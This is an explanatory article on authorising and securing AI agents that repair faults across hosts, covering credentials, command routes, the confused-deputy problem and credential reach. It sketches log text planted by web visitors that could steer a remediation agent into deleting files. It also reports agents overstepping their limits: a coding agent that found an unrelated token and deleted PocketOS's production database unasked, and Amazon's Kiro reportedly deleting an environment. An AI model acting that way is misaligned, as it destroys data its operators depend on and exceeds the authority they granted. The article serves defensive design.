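# Authorising and securing automatic remediation across hosts by AI agents

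## What is automatic remediation, and why does it cross from one host to another?

Automatic remediation is the use of software to correct faults in running computer systems. A remediation may be a restart, a rollback to an earlier version of a program, a deletion of files or an edit to a configuration. It takes place on a host, which is a machine, virtual machine or cloud resource that an operator can change separately from the others. Engineers have written such software for decades, mostly as scripts that respond to one known fault with one known action. More recently, companies have begun to use remediation agents, which are programs built on a language model that diagnose a fault and then propose a correction or carry it out.

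A large service runs on many hosts, and a fault often appears on a different host from the one that needs correcting. The remediation software then needs a way to reach the second host and permission to change it. Software that can change many hosts can also damage many of them, by mistake or because an attacker prompts it to, and most of the difficulty in authorising and securing automatic remediation comes from this risk.

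### The remediation loop

Such software, old or new, detects a fault, diagnoses the cause, chooses an action, executes it and verifies that the fault has gone. If the fault persists, the software repeats these steps. Detection and diagnosis depend on telemetry, the records that a system keeps about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, divide these records into metrics (measurements such as processor load or memory use), logs (entries for single events, such as error messages) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handle it).

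An early statement of the idea came from IBM, which published a manifesto in October 2001 warning that software systems of tens of millions of lines of code were outgrowing the people who had to install, tune and maintain them. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described the proposed remedy, computing systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives set by administrators. The name alludes to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate without conscious attention. In their design, an "autonomic manager" looks after each ordinary resource, such as a database or a storage unit, by monitoring it, analysing the readings, planning a response and executing it. Their diagram has no separate box for verification, but in their account of "self-healing" the system retests after installing a patch.

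Their example is an upgrade to an accounting system that brings in five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of which module depends on which to infer which of the three is at fault, and sends a ticket to a human developer. Correcting the problem before diagnosing it is safe here because the old version is still available, but many remediations have no such fallback.

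Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over the work in stages, with software first collecting information, later advising, and eventually acting on lower-level decisions by itself. Engineers now use the term "autonomy level" to describe which steps a system runs without a person. The last stage came slowly for systems that relied on machine learning. Zhang and colleagues found that, before language models, deep-learning work on remediation had mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution.

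### Runbooks and agents

A runbook, or playbook, is a written procedure for a known fault. In the older kind of automatic remediation, an engineer turns the runbook into a script and ties it to an alert. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the company's name for the work of keeping services running), argues that an alert that merits only a robotic response should not wake anyone. If a team cannot remove the root cause of such an alert, the chapter recommends automating the response completely.

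An engineer who writes a runbook chooses the action in advance. For example, a script might delete compressed logs older than thirty days from one named directory whenever a web host's disk passes 90% full. Colleagues can read the script, test it on a spare machine and give it exactly the permissions it needs. But it covers only the faults its author foresaw, and it still deletes old logs when something else has filled the disk.

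A remediation agent works out what action to take during the incident. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents in network and IT operations, gives the example of a service that becomes too slow after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes, runs a few queries on logs, metrics and traces to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a mitigation, such as switching off a new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. The proposal goes through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system before it is fully executed.

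*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent of this type built by Google. When the agent receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a root cause and selects a mitigation. A human engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent acts alone on minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to a person.

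An agent differs from a runbook in degree. Google's AI Operator requests actions from a list of permitted tools, such as draining traffic from a site or adding capacity. A separate component provides the list and turns each request into a concrete plan, so AI Operator does not run scripts it has written itself on production machines. An agent that can type any command into a shell has far more freedom. But even in Google's design, the agent decides during the incident which tool to use and on what target. Nobody has reviewed that combination beforehand, so either something checks it on the spot or somebody has limited in advance the class of actions the agent can request.

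It is harder to establish how well agents choose actions than how well they read and diagnose. Bilal and colleagues distinguish tools that only read from tools that can write, and they further divide write tools into those that can propose a change and those that can execute it. They judge the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete for configuration changes and unattended operation. Google's published figures fit that judgement. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit AI-written hypotheses about the cause with a 10% cut in the average time to mitigate an incident, and automatically assembled dashboards with a cut of roughly 44% for the incidents they support, but both only assist a human engineer. They report that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't give an error rate.

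Agents will work alongside scripts, often on the same hosts. *AI in SRE*, a shorter account of Google's plans by Malesevic and Heiser, states as a principle that AI need not replace conventional automation that already works.

### Why symptom and cause sit on different hosts

Google's monitoring chapter distinguishes what is broken, the symptom, from why it is broken, the cause. Its first example is a web server that returns HTTP 500 errors, the generic code for a server-side failure, because database servers are refusing connections. In most sizeable services, the web server and the database servers are separate machines. The labels also depend on who is looking, since slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer in charge of the database but a cause to the engineer in charge of the website.

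One host's telemetry is therefore seldom enough. To explain a slow page, an engineer needs the database's speed as measured from both the web server and the database itself. Without both measurements, a slow database looks the same as a bad network link between the two machines. Google reports only limited success with writing such dependencies into fixed rules, and few of its teams maintain complex ones because the infrastructure keeps changing. This helps explain the appeal of agents, which, in Malesevic and Heiser's account, consult data on topology and dependencies before they form a hypothesis. But if that data is out of date, an agent will apply the correction to the wrong machine.

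A symptom can appear far from its cause. In August 2023 Toyota suspended production at its domestic plants because the servers that process its parts orders became unavailable. The company traced the failure to maintenance work on 27 August, when staff were deleting and reorganising accumulated data in a database and the procedure ran out of disk space. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota could not switch to it. Toyota restored the service on 29 August by transferring the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants restarted the next day.

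### A web host, a database host and an operations host

Suppose a similar fault occurs on a smaller scale. Host W is a web server that queries a database on host D, which runs PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. A remediation agent runs on host O, which belongs to the operations team. D's disk fills up and W starts to return errors to visitors. The agent reads W's logs, concludes that D has run out of space and proposes to delete old files there.

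The contents of W's logs depend on what D was writing at that moment. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *ENOSPC* page (the title is the operating system's code for a full device), a transaction that was adding data to a table on one of the common file systems fails with a message about the lack of space, and the server keeps running. That message can easily end up in W's logs. The same page says that the whole server crashes if it runs out of space while writing its write-ahead log, the record of changes from which it recovers after a crash. W may then record only a failed connection, and an agent that has read only W's logs is guessing about D. *Disk Full Failure*, in PostgreSQL's official manual, similarly warns that a full data disk may prevent useful activity without corrupting data, while a full log disk may shut the server down.

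Deleting files is a reasonable first response, and the manual treats it as the ordinary remedy, with moving data elsewhere as the fallback. The danger is deleting the wrong files. Before version 10, PostgreSQL kept its write-ahead log in a directory called pg_xlog and its transaction status in one called pg_clog. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes*, users occasionally mistook the contents for inessential log files and deleted them, "causing irrecoverable data loss", so the developers renamed both directories. A language model that works from file names and sizes could make the same mistake. The write-ahead log may also be what filled the disk. The server may keep old log records for a replica that has stopped reading them, and according to the PostgreSQL wiki, these can then accumulate without limit. The largest and oldest-looking files on D may therefore be ones it needs.

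### Identity, credential, authorisation and approval

Before D deletes the files, some system has to settle four things that people often lump together as "access". Identity is who is acting, in this case the agent on O, not the engineer who installed it or another program on O. A credential is a key, token or certificate that proves this identity and lets its holder act on D. Authorisation is what that identity may do. For example, a rule might let the agent only read disk usage on D and delete files from one archive directory. Approval is a person's decision to let one proposed action run, as when the on-call engineer looks at the list of files and agrees to their deletion.

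If the agent borrows an engineer's key, the credential is valid, but D records the engineer as the one who deleted the files, and a later investigator cannot tell whether the engineer or the agent did it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out at Google by requiring agents to have identities separate from those of people. Agents also must not operate with their developers' standing credentials and should receive access only on demand. They worry that a single errant prompt could otherwise bring down serving infrastructure worldwide.

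Having a credential is also different from being authorised, though the two are easily confused. A key to the administrator's account on D lets the agent do whatever an administrator can, including dropping the database, even though nobody decided that the agent should be able to. If the same key opens forty other hosts, the agent can reach those too.

An action can be approved without being authorised, and vice versa. An engineer may approve a deletion that policy forbids, and D should still refuse it. A standing rule may authorise a deletion that no person has looked at. Google's control component uses both approval and authorisation. It runs its own checks before every action, and when it finds an elevated risk, it holds back an action that would otherwise have run unattended and asks a human to approve it.

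Some of these concerns are old. Kephart and Chess wanted the parts of an autonomic system to identify themselves and verify the identity of whatever they communicated with, and they listed authorisation among the problems of systems that cross company boundaries. Agreed practice for AI agents is still forming. NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. It has since released a summary of the comments it received and, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

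### Where data and authority change hands

Repairing D crosses several trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

| Step | From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Visitors | W | Requests, parts of which W copies into its logs |
| Diagnose | W | Agent on O | Log text |
| Diagnose | D | Agent on O | Disk usage and file names, if the agent may read them |
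| Choose | Agent on O | On-call engineer | The proposed deletion and the reasons for it |
| Choose | On-call engineer | Agent on O | Approval |
| Execute | Agent on O | D | The delete command, with a credential |
| Verify | W and D | Agent on O | Fresh telemetry |

Only the approval and the delete command carry authority. The earlier crossings carry only data, but that data can still do harm because strangers write part of W's logs. A web server commonly records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. This text travels to O, where it feeds into a decision that leads to a deletion on D, a machine the visitors have no authority over. If the text sways that decision in their favour, the agent has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority has manipulated into misusing it.

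At the execution step, D receives a command and a valid credential, but not W's logs or the agent's reasoning. It therefore cannot check whether the deletion is a sensible fix for W's errors. It can only apply whatever rules its administrators have set for the identity tied to that credential.

On the return crossing, the agent can also miss damage it did on D. An agent that ends its loop when the alert clears, as AI Operator does, will in this case be watching for errors on W. Suppose the old files on D included the only good backup. Deleting them would free the space and stop the errors, so the agent would close the incident as resolved, and nobody would know the backup was gone until they needed to restore from it.

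## By what routes does a remediation command reach another host, and whose authority does it carry?

The agent on O has proposed to delete old files on D, and the on-call engineer has agreed. The agent can now log in to D, send a command to a management program running on D, or call the API of the cloud provider that hosts D. It can also edit a declaration that an orchestrator enforces, or ask another agent to do the work. The route determines which machine holds the credential, how much D can check before the change happens, and whether D's log identifies the requester.

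### Remote login

The most direct route is SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a Unix machine over a network. In OpenSSH, its most common implementation, O holds a private key, and an administrator has added the matching public key to a list on D for one account, say "postgres". When O connects, D proves its identity with a host key, which O compares with the copy it saved from an earlier connection. O then uses its private key to sign data unique to this connection. If the signature matches a public key on the list, D opens a session as "postgres", and the agent can do whatever that account can.

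D can verify that the client has a listed key and which network address it connects from, but not which program on O used the key. By default, OpenSSH on D logs the account, the address and a fingerprint of the key, but not the commands run in the session. In D's key list, an administrator can limit a key to connections from O's address and have D run one fixed program, such as a clean-up script for the archive directory, whatever command the client sends.

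Ansible, a widely used open-source automation tool, usually logs in to each target over SSH, copies small programs there, runs them and collects the results. Event-Driven Ansible adds rules that start such a run when a matching event arrives, such as an alert about D's disk. The machine that runs Ansible needs a working login for every host it manages, which makes it a controller, a server with authority over many hosts.

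### A management program on D

D can instead run a program that connects to a controller and waits for commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplies one called SSM Agent as part of its Systems Manager service. SSM Agent does not use a language model. According to AWS's *Working with SSM Agent*, it takes requests from the service, runs them as specified and sends back their status.

To delete the files this way, the remediation agent on O calls the SendCommand operation with its own AWS credential. Systems Manager checks whether that identity may send commands to D and, if so, passes the command to SSM Agent. The remediation agent's credential never reaches D. SSM Agent has a separate credential, which identifies D to the service. On machines outside Amazon's cloud, SSM Agent also computes a fingerprint from the machine's attributes. According to AWS's *Learn technical details about the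 SSM Agent*, this prevents several machines from connecting as the same one.

D can check much less about the requester. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists the fields of the command message that SSM Agent receives. They cover the script, its parameters, a command ID and where to send the output. No field identifies the requester, so D can apparently confirm only that the order came from Systems Manager.

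SSM Agent also runs as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine. AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* warns that anyone with permission to send it commands therefore has root rights too. The page recommends limiting each identity to hosts with certain tags, so that junior engineers can run commands on test servers but not production ones. The identity still has root rights on the hosts it can reach. Administrators can limit what it does there by restricting it to particular prewritten commands, which makes an AI agent using that identity closer to a runbook.

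On Linux, SSM Agent keeps its log files in a directory on D (AWS, *How do I troubleshoot Systems Manager Agent*). The requester's identity is in CloudTrail, which records API calls for the whole AWS account, including the caller, network address and time of SendCommand calls (AWS, 2025). By default, its history goes back 90 days. An investigator has to match the two records by command ID or time. Even then, CloudTrail may name only a role, an AWS identity that people and programs can assume temporarily. If the remediation agent shares its role with other software, the entry may not show which one sent the command.

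A controller of this kind has root access to every host that accepts its commands, which makes it a valuable target, as a later section describes.

### The cloud provider's API

If D is a virtual machine, the cloud provider can stop it, enlarge its disk or delete it from outside. The agent on O sends a signed request to the provider's API, and the provider checks the agent's identity and permissions before making the change. D does not verify the request. Its system log may show a shutdown and a restart, but the caller's name is in the provider's log. A sample entry from AWS's CloudTrail log records that a user named Mateo started a virtual machine.

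File permissions inside D offer little protection here. When nobody can log in to a machine, AWS's troubleshooting page recommends stopping it, detaching its main disk and attaching the disk to another machine to read the logs. An agent permitted to do this could also read PostgreSQL's data files or any key on the disk, unless decrypting the disk requires a further permission. The PocketOS deletion, which the next section covers, also went through a provider's API.

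Companies often divide their machines among several AWS accounts, partly to contain damage. Systems Manager Automation, which runs runbooks, can cross those divisions from one central account. AWS describes the set-up:

1. An administrator creates an "administration role" in the central account and an "execution role" in every account that the runbooks should reach.
2. The agent, or whoever else starts a runbook, needs permission to pass the administration role to Automation.
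3. Automation uses the administration role to assume the execution role in each target account.
4. The execution role's permissions determine what the runbook can change there.

In one of AWS's examples, a single command restarts every virtual machine in three regions across an entire organisation. Optional settings limit how many accounts or machines the runbook changes at once and stop it after a chosen number of errors. These settings would slow a mistaken restart but might not stop it, because an unwanted restart can still succeed without an error.

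The authority behind an automation depends on how someone starts it. For a simple automation without a service role, AWS creates a temporary session in the user's name that expires after 12 hours. With a service role, the role performs the actions. AWS presents this as better for auditing because one central role acts instead of many separate accounts. But the log entry for the change then names the role, so an investigator must find an earlier entry to learn who started the automation. When an automation runs across accounts, the central account's output lists only the IDs of the automations it started in other accounts, so the investigator must look up the details in each one.

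Commercial remediation agents may act under their own authority or someone else's. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an agent with a "managed identity", for which the platform handles the credentials. The customer gives this identity either read-only or privileged access to chosen resources. When a read-only agent needs to restart a service, it asks an administrator for authorisation and acts on that person's behalf. Microsoft says the agent returns to its own identity once the task is complete. This limits the agent's standing permissions, but one incident can then involve two authorities, the agent's for the diagnosis and an administrator's for the restart.

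### An orchestrator that restores a declared state

An orchestrator assigns programs to hosts and keeps comparing what is running with a declared state. In Kubernetes, the best-known orchestrator, a central API server holds this declaration, for example that three copies of the web program should run at version 5. To roll back a bad release on W, the agent on O changes the declared version number. The API server authenticates the agent, checks its permissions and stores the edit. Control programs then compare the new declaration with what is running and arrange for replacement containers, the packages in which Kubernetes runs programs. A scheduler assigns each container to a host, where a local program called the kubelet starts it. If D's database runs under Kubernetes, the agent could fix the full disk by raising the declared size of the storage volume, if the storage system allows it.

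The agent's credential works only on the API server, and the kubelet on D has its own. D can verify that it is connected to the right API server, but the container's description doesn't include an authenticated name for the person or agent who made the edit. D's logs record containers starting and stopping. The API server can record the requester's identity in an audit log, but only if an administrator has configured one. In that log, the entry for the edit names the agent, but the entries for the resulting containers name Kubernetes's own control programs.

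Kubernetes checks the agent's permission only when the edit arrives, but enforces the edit until someone corrects the declaration. If an engineer logs in to a host and stops a faulty container, Kubernetes restarts it because the declaration still specifies it. Revoking the agent's credential doesn't reverse the edit either.

### A request from one agent to another

Suppose the database team runs its own agent and lets no other agent act on D. The agent on O must then ask the database agent to free some space. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, standardises such requests. Each agent publishes a description of its skills and the authentication it requires. The calling agent obtains a suitable credential separately, attaches it to a web request and describes the task in a message.

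The agent on O holds a credential for the database agent, and the database agent holds one for D. The database agent reaches D by one of the other routes, perhaps an SSH login, so D can verify only the database agent's credential and logs only that agent's session. The database agent can authenticate the agent on O, but it receives the on-call engineer's approval as a sentence in a message, which anyone able to influence the agent on O could have put there. (Delegation tokens, covered in a later section, are one way to pass on proof of who is behind a request.) *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) includes handoffs between agents in the content an attacker may control, along with web pages and emails.

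*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a check for agents that hand tasks to sub-agents. The software around the model checks that each action falls within the delegating agent's authority. It also records which component acted, which principal (the person or system responsible) it acted for, and what approval was in force. The rule suits sub-agents inside one system but fits the database team's arrangement less well. The agent on O has no authority over D to pass on, so a strict version would block every request. The team would need a separate rule for what the agent on O may ask for.

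Such records are not yet standard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

The route determines where an investigator should look to find out who asked for the change. D's own log contains much information about this only when the command arrived by remote login.

| Route | Credential held on O | What D can verify | What D's log records |
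|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login | Private key for D | Possession of the key, source address | Account, address, key fingerprint |
| Management program | Credential for the controller | That the order came from the controller | That a command ran, and its status |
| Cloud provider's API | Credential for the provider | Nothing | At most the effect, such as a restart |
| Orchestrator | Credential for the API server | That the assignment came from the API server | Containers starting and stopping |
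| Another agent | Credential for that agent | That agent's credential | That agent's session |

### The confused deputy

All of these checks concern the credential behind a command, so they can't show whose wishes the command serves. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff later gave the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

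Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the permission. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem, because some users could have had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. The directory also held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the check whenever new ones appeared. The underlying fault, in his view, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

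Hardy prefers to solve this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Like the compiler, the agent on O uses another party's authority, here the operations team's, while reading text that outsiders partly write, here the logs of W's visitors. A visitor could send a browser name worded like a maintenance note that recommends clearing a certain directory on D.

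The agent's case is harder than the compiler's for two reasons. First, Tymshare's operating system had identified the user and could have checked that user's rights, whereas W's visitors have no account on D. Second, the compiler received the file name as a separate item, whereas a language model reads log lines, runbooks and the engineer's instructions as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which of them led it to a particular path. Tymshare's remedy of choosing an authority for each request relies on the program distinguishing its sources.

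Mellafe Zuvic shows the same weakness in software for building agents. His test used a fixed tool call in place of a manipulated model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain, a popular agent framework, executed it under its default settings. LangChain looks up the tool by name and usually checks the form of the arguments, but by default it doesn't check whether the particular account is allowed. Because the call was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often such manipulation succeeds. A well-formed path to the wrong directory on D would be accepted in the same way.

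Hardy's remedy partly applies here. The operations team could give the agent access only to D's archive directory. A planted log line might then affect which archived files the agent deletes, but it could not make the agent delete the write-ahead log. If the only good backup is in the archive directory, though, the agent can still delete it.

### External IDs and source conditions

Cloud providers have dealt with one version of this problem, in which one customer of a shared service tries to use it against another. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* illustrates it with Example Corp, which monitors its customers' AWS accounts. You create a role in your account, allow Example Corp to assume it and tell the company the role's name. The name isn't secret, so another customer could learn or guess it and give it to Example Corp as their own. Example Corp would then use its access to your account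 on that customer's behalf.

The safeguard is an external ID, a value that Example Corp generates for each customer. Suppose yours is 12345 and the other customer's is 67890. You add a condition to your role so that Example Corp can assume it only with a request that includes 12345. When the other customer submits your role's name, Example Corp attaches 67890, the ID of the customer who asked, and AWS refuses the request. This works even if the other customer knows your ID, since Example Corp would still send 67890. The protection depends on Example Corp choosing the IDs and attaching the right one every time. If customers could supply their own, an attacker could enter 12345.

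AWS's own services can become confused deputies too. CloudTrail can deliver one account's logs to a storage bucket in another. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can configure CloudTrail to write there. AWS therefore identifies in each such request the resource, account and organisation on whose behalf the service is acting, and the bucket's owner can require particular values. For example, the condition aws:SourceArn can limit access to requests made on behalf of a specific resource, and aws:SourceAccount to those made on behalf of a specific account.

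AWS applies these conditions to its own operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent. The agent's role in a customer's account accepts requests only from agent workspaces in the same account, which AWS calls confused-deputy protection. The role grants read-only permissions for investigation. To let the agent investigate another account, an administrator has to create a role there.

External IDs and source conditions identify the customer a service is working for. They don't help when a visitor's text in W's logs misleads the agent on O. The resulting request comes from the right account with the right ID, so stopping it requires a check on the action itself.

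### Reach

The damage a misled or mistaken agent can do depends on its reach, the set of hosts its identity lets it change. That set is often larger than the administrator intended, because hosts store credentials for other hosts.

Reach can be worked out as a graph. The identities and hosts are points, and a credential is a link from an identity to each host that the credential opens. A credential stored on one of those hosts adds links to further hosts, provided the identity's access is sufficient to read it. The calculation repeats two steps:

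1. List every host that the identity's current credentials open.
2. Add every credential that the identity can read on those hosts.

It ends when a round adds nothing new, and the hosts on the list are the identity's reach.

If 40 hosts form four groups of ten, with D in the first group, a credential that all the hosts share reaches 40, a group credential reaches 10, and a credential for a single task on D reaches 1. If somebody has left a credential for the second group on D, where the agent can read it, the single-task credential reaches D and the ten hosts of the second group, 11 in all. If a host in the second group also stores a credential for the third, the total rises to 21, and a similar credential for the fourth group raises it to 31.

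| Credential issued to the agent | Further credentials it can read | Hosts reached |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | None needed | 40 |
| First group | None | 10 |
| First group | One for the second group | 20 |
| Single task on D | None | 1 |
| Single task on D | One for the rest of D's own group | 10 |
| Single task on D | One for the second group | 11 |
| Single task on D | The shared credential | 40 |

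In the last row, the administrator has issued the narrowest possible credential, but the agent can still change every host because it can read the shared credential on D.

The route affects whether the AI agent can read a stored credential. In one configuration, according to AWS, SSM Agent keeps temporary credentials in a file that only root can read. An AI agent that logs in to D over SSH as "postgres" can't normally open that file, but one that may run any script on D through SSM Agent can, because the script runs as root. An AI agent with enough access to the cloud provider's API could read the file from a detached disk. In Kubernetes, an identity that may create containers in one subdivision of the cluster can usually attach the secrets stored there, so it gains links without logging in to any host.

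A stored credential can also take effect without anyone looking for it. AWS describes an engineer who installs its command-line tool on a managed machine for other work and leaves credentials in a file under the root account. SSM Agent checks that file before using the identity the administrator attached to the machine, so its next command may run with permissions nobody intended.

The number of hosts an agent can reach is only a rough guide to the possible harm. A credential that can do no more than restart 40 web servers may be less dangerous than one that can drop the database on D. The number also changes as temporary credentials expire and engineers leave new ones behind. If a rule limits an agent to hosts tagged as test servers, anyone who can edit the tags can extend the agent's reach to a production server without issuing a credential.

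## How does remediation cause damage when nobody is attacking?

A credential with too much reach does harm only when software misuses it, which can happen without an attacker. Operators' own reports and press accounts of such accidents point to at least five causes. The software may act outside its task, hold wider permissions than anyone intended, misread the fault, overwrite another program's work, or attempt a correction that depends on something that has already failed. The first two cases below involve AI agents, and the rest involve ordinary automation. Most accidents have more than one cause, so assigning each to a single cause is partly a matter of judgement.

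### An action outside the task

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The database was hosted by a cloud provider called Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blames a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

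To do this, the agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume that held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

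When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an answer after the event and may produce a plausible story. The deletion request is better evidence. It contained a volume ID but no environment name, so nothing in it distinguished staging from production.

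The agent also had written safety rules. The one Crane cites forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a disk through a cloud provider's API isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although its purpose was obvious. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the model could still have failed to follow it, and Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

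Railway agrees with much of this. Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the API accepted the request because the token was valid, as it would have for a deployment script. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately.

The two accounts differ on tokens. Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project that customers can restrict to a single environment, and says the PocketOS token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to create. But apart from a scheme for third-party apps, he lists no token limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. If PocketOS needed a token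 to manage its production domains, even one restricted to the production environment could presumably have deleted the production volume.

They also differ on backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane could not have known this at the time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

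Full recovery of PocketOS's data is better supported than partial recovery, though the evidence rests on statements by Railway and its customer. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Early reports stop before the recovery, and some remain uncorrected. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* agrees that Railway restored the data but still reports a three-month gap. That gap matches the old backup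 Crane restored first, so it may come from his original post.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. Railway already knew that these deletions had no delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee tells a customer whose volume was deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. The new delay can make a successful deletion look like a failure. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another customer complains that every attempt at deletion reports success but the volume remains. Railway's support bot told that customer in August that nobody could shorten the delay. An agent that checks its own work could also wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed and try something more drastic.

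The 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion, but it would not have blocked the request. A token that could only edit domains would have blocked it, and so might a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone, which is one of Crane's demands. That step would have had to cover direct API calls, because the PocketOS agent called the API instead of using Railway's command-line tool. Railway's documentation says the tool refuses to delete files from a volume when an AI agent runs it, but a refusal built into the tool would not have stopped this agent.

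### Permissions wider than intended

The PocketOS agent got its excess authority by searching for it. An agent can also start with too much authority, because someone has misconfigured its role or let it use an engineer's. This may have happened at Amazon in December 2025, when Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The press and Amazon disagree about the cause.

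The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, work on a problem, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. One source, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

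In a rebuttal on its corporate site, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also disputes the scale, saying the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to GeekWire, Amazon said no customers enquired about it.

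The Financial Times also reported a second incident. According to The Decoder, Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's later rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident was confined to Amazon's internal systems, but the rebuttal doesn't indicate that a second incident happened.

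Much of the disagreement is about which cause to blame. The role made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, an AI agent chose it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have. Neither side is a neutral witness, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. According to TechRadar, AWS wrote an internal report on the incident but never released it. As of July 2026, the newest entry on AWS's list of post-event summaries covered an outage in October 2025. Without a public technical report, outsiders can't judge whether the deletion was a reasonable response to the original problem, or how far the role's permissions exceeded what Amazon intended.

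The two accounts imply similar safeguards. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a second engineer might have rejected it. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Kiro's default request for authorisation is a weaker check because it goes to the engineer who has just delegated the job and may want to move on to something else. If Kiro had had a separate identity, as Google requires, somebody would at least have had to decide what it was allowed to delete.

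### A detector that misreads a network break

Software made damaging corrections long before it used language models. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how a 43-second network break led to more than 24 hours of degraded service.

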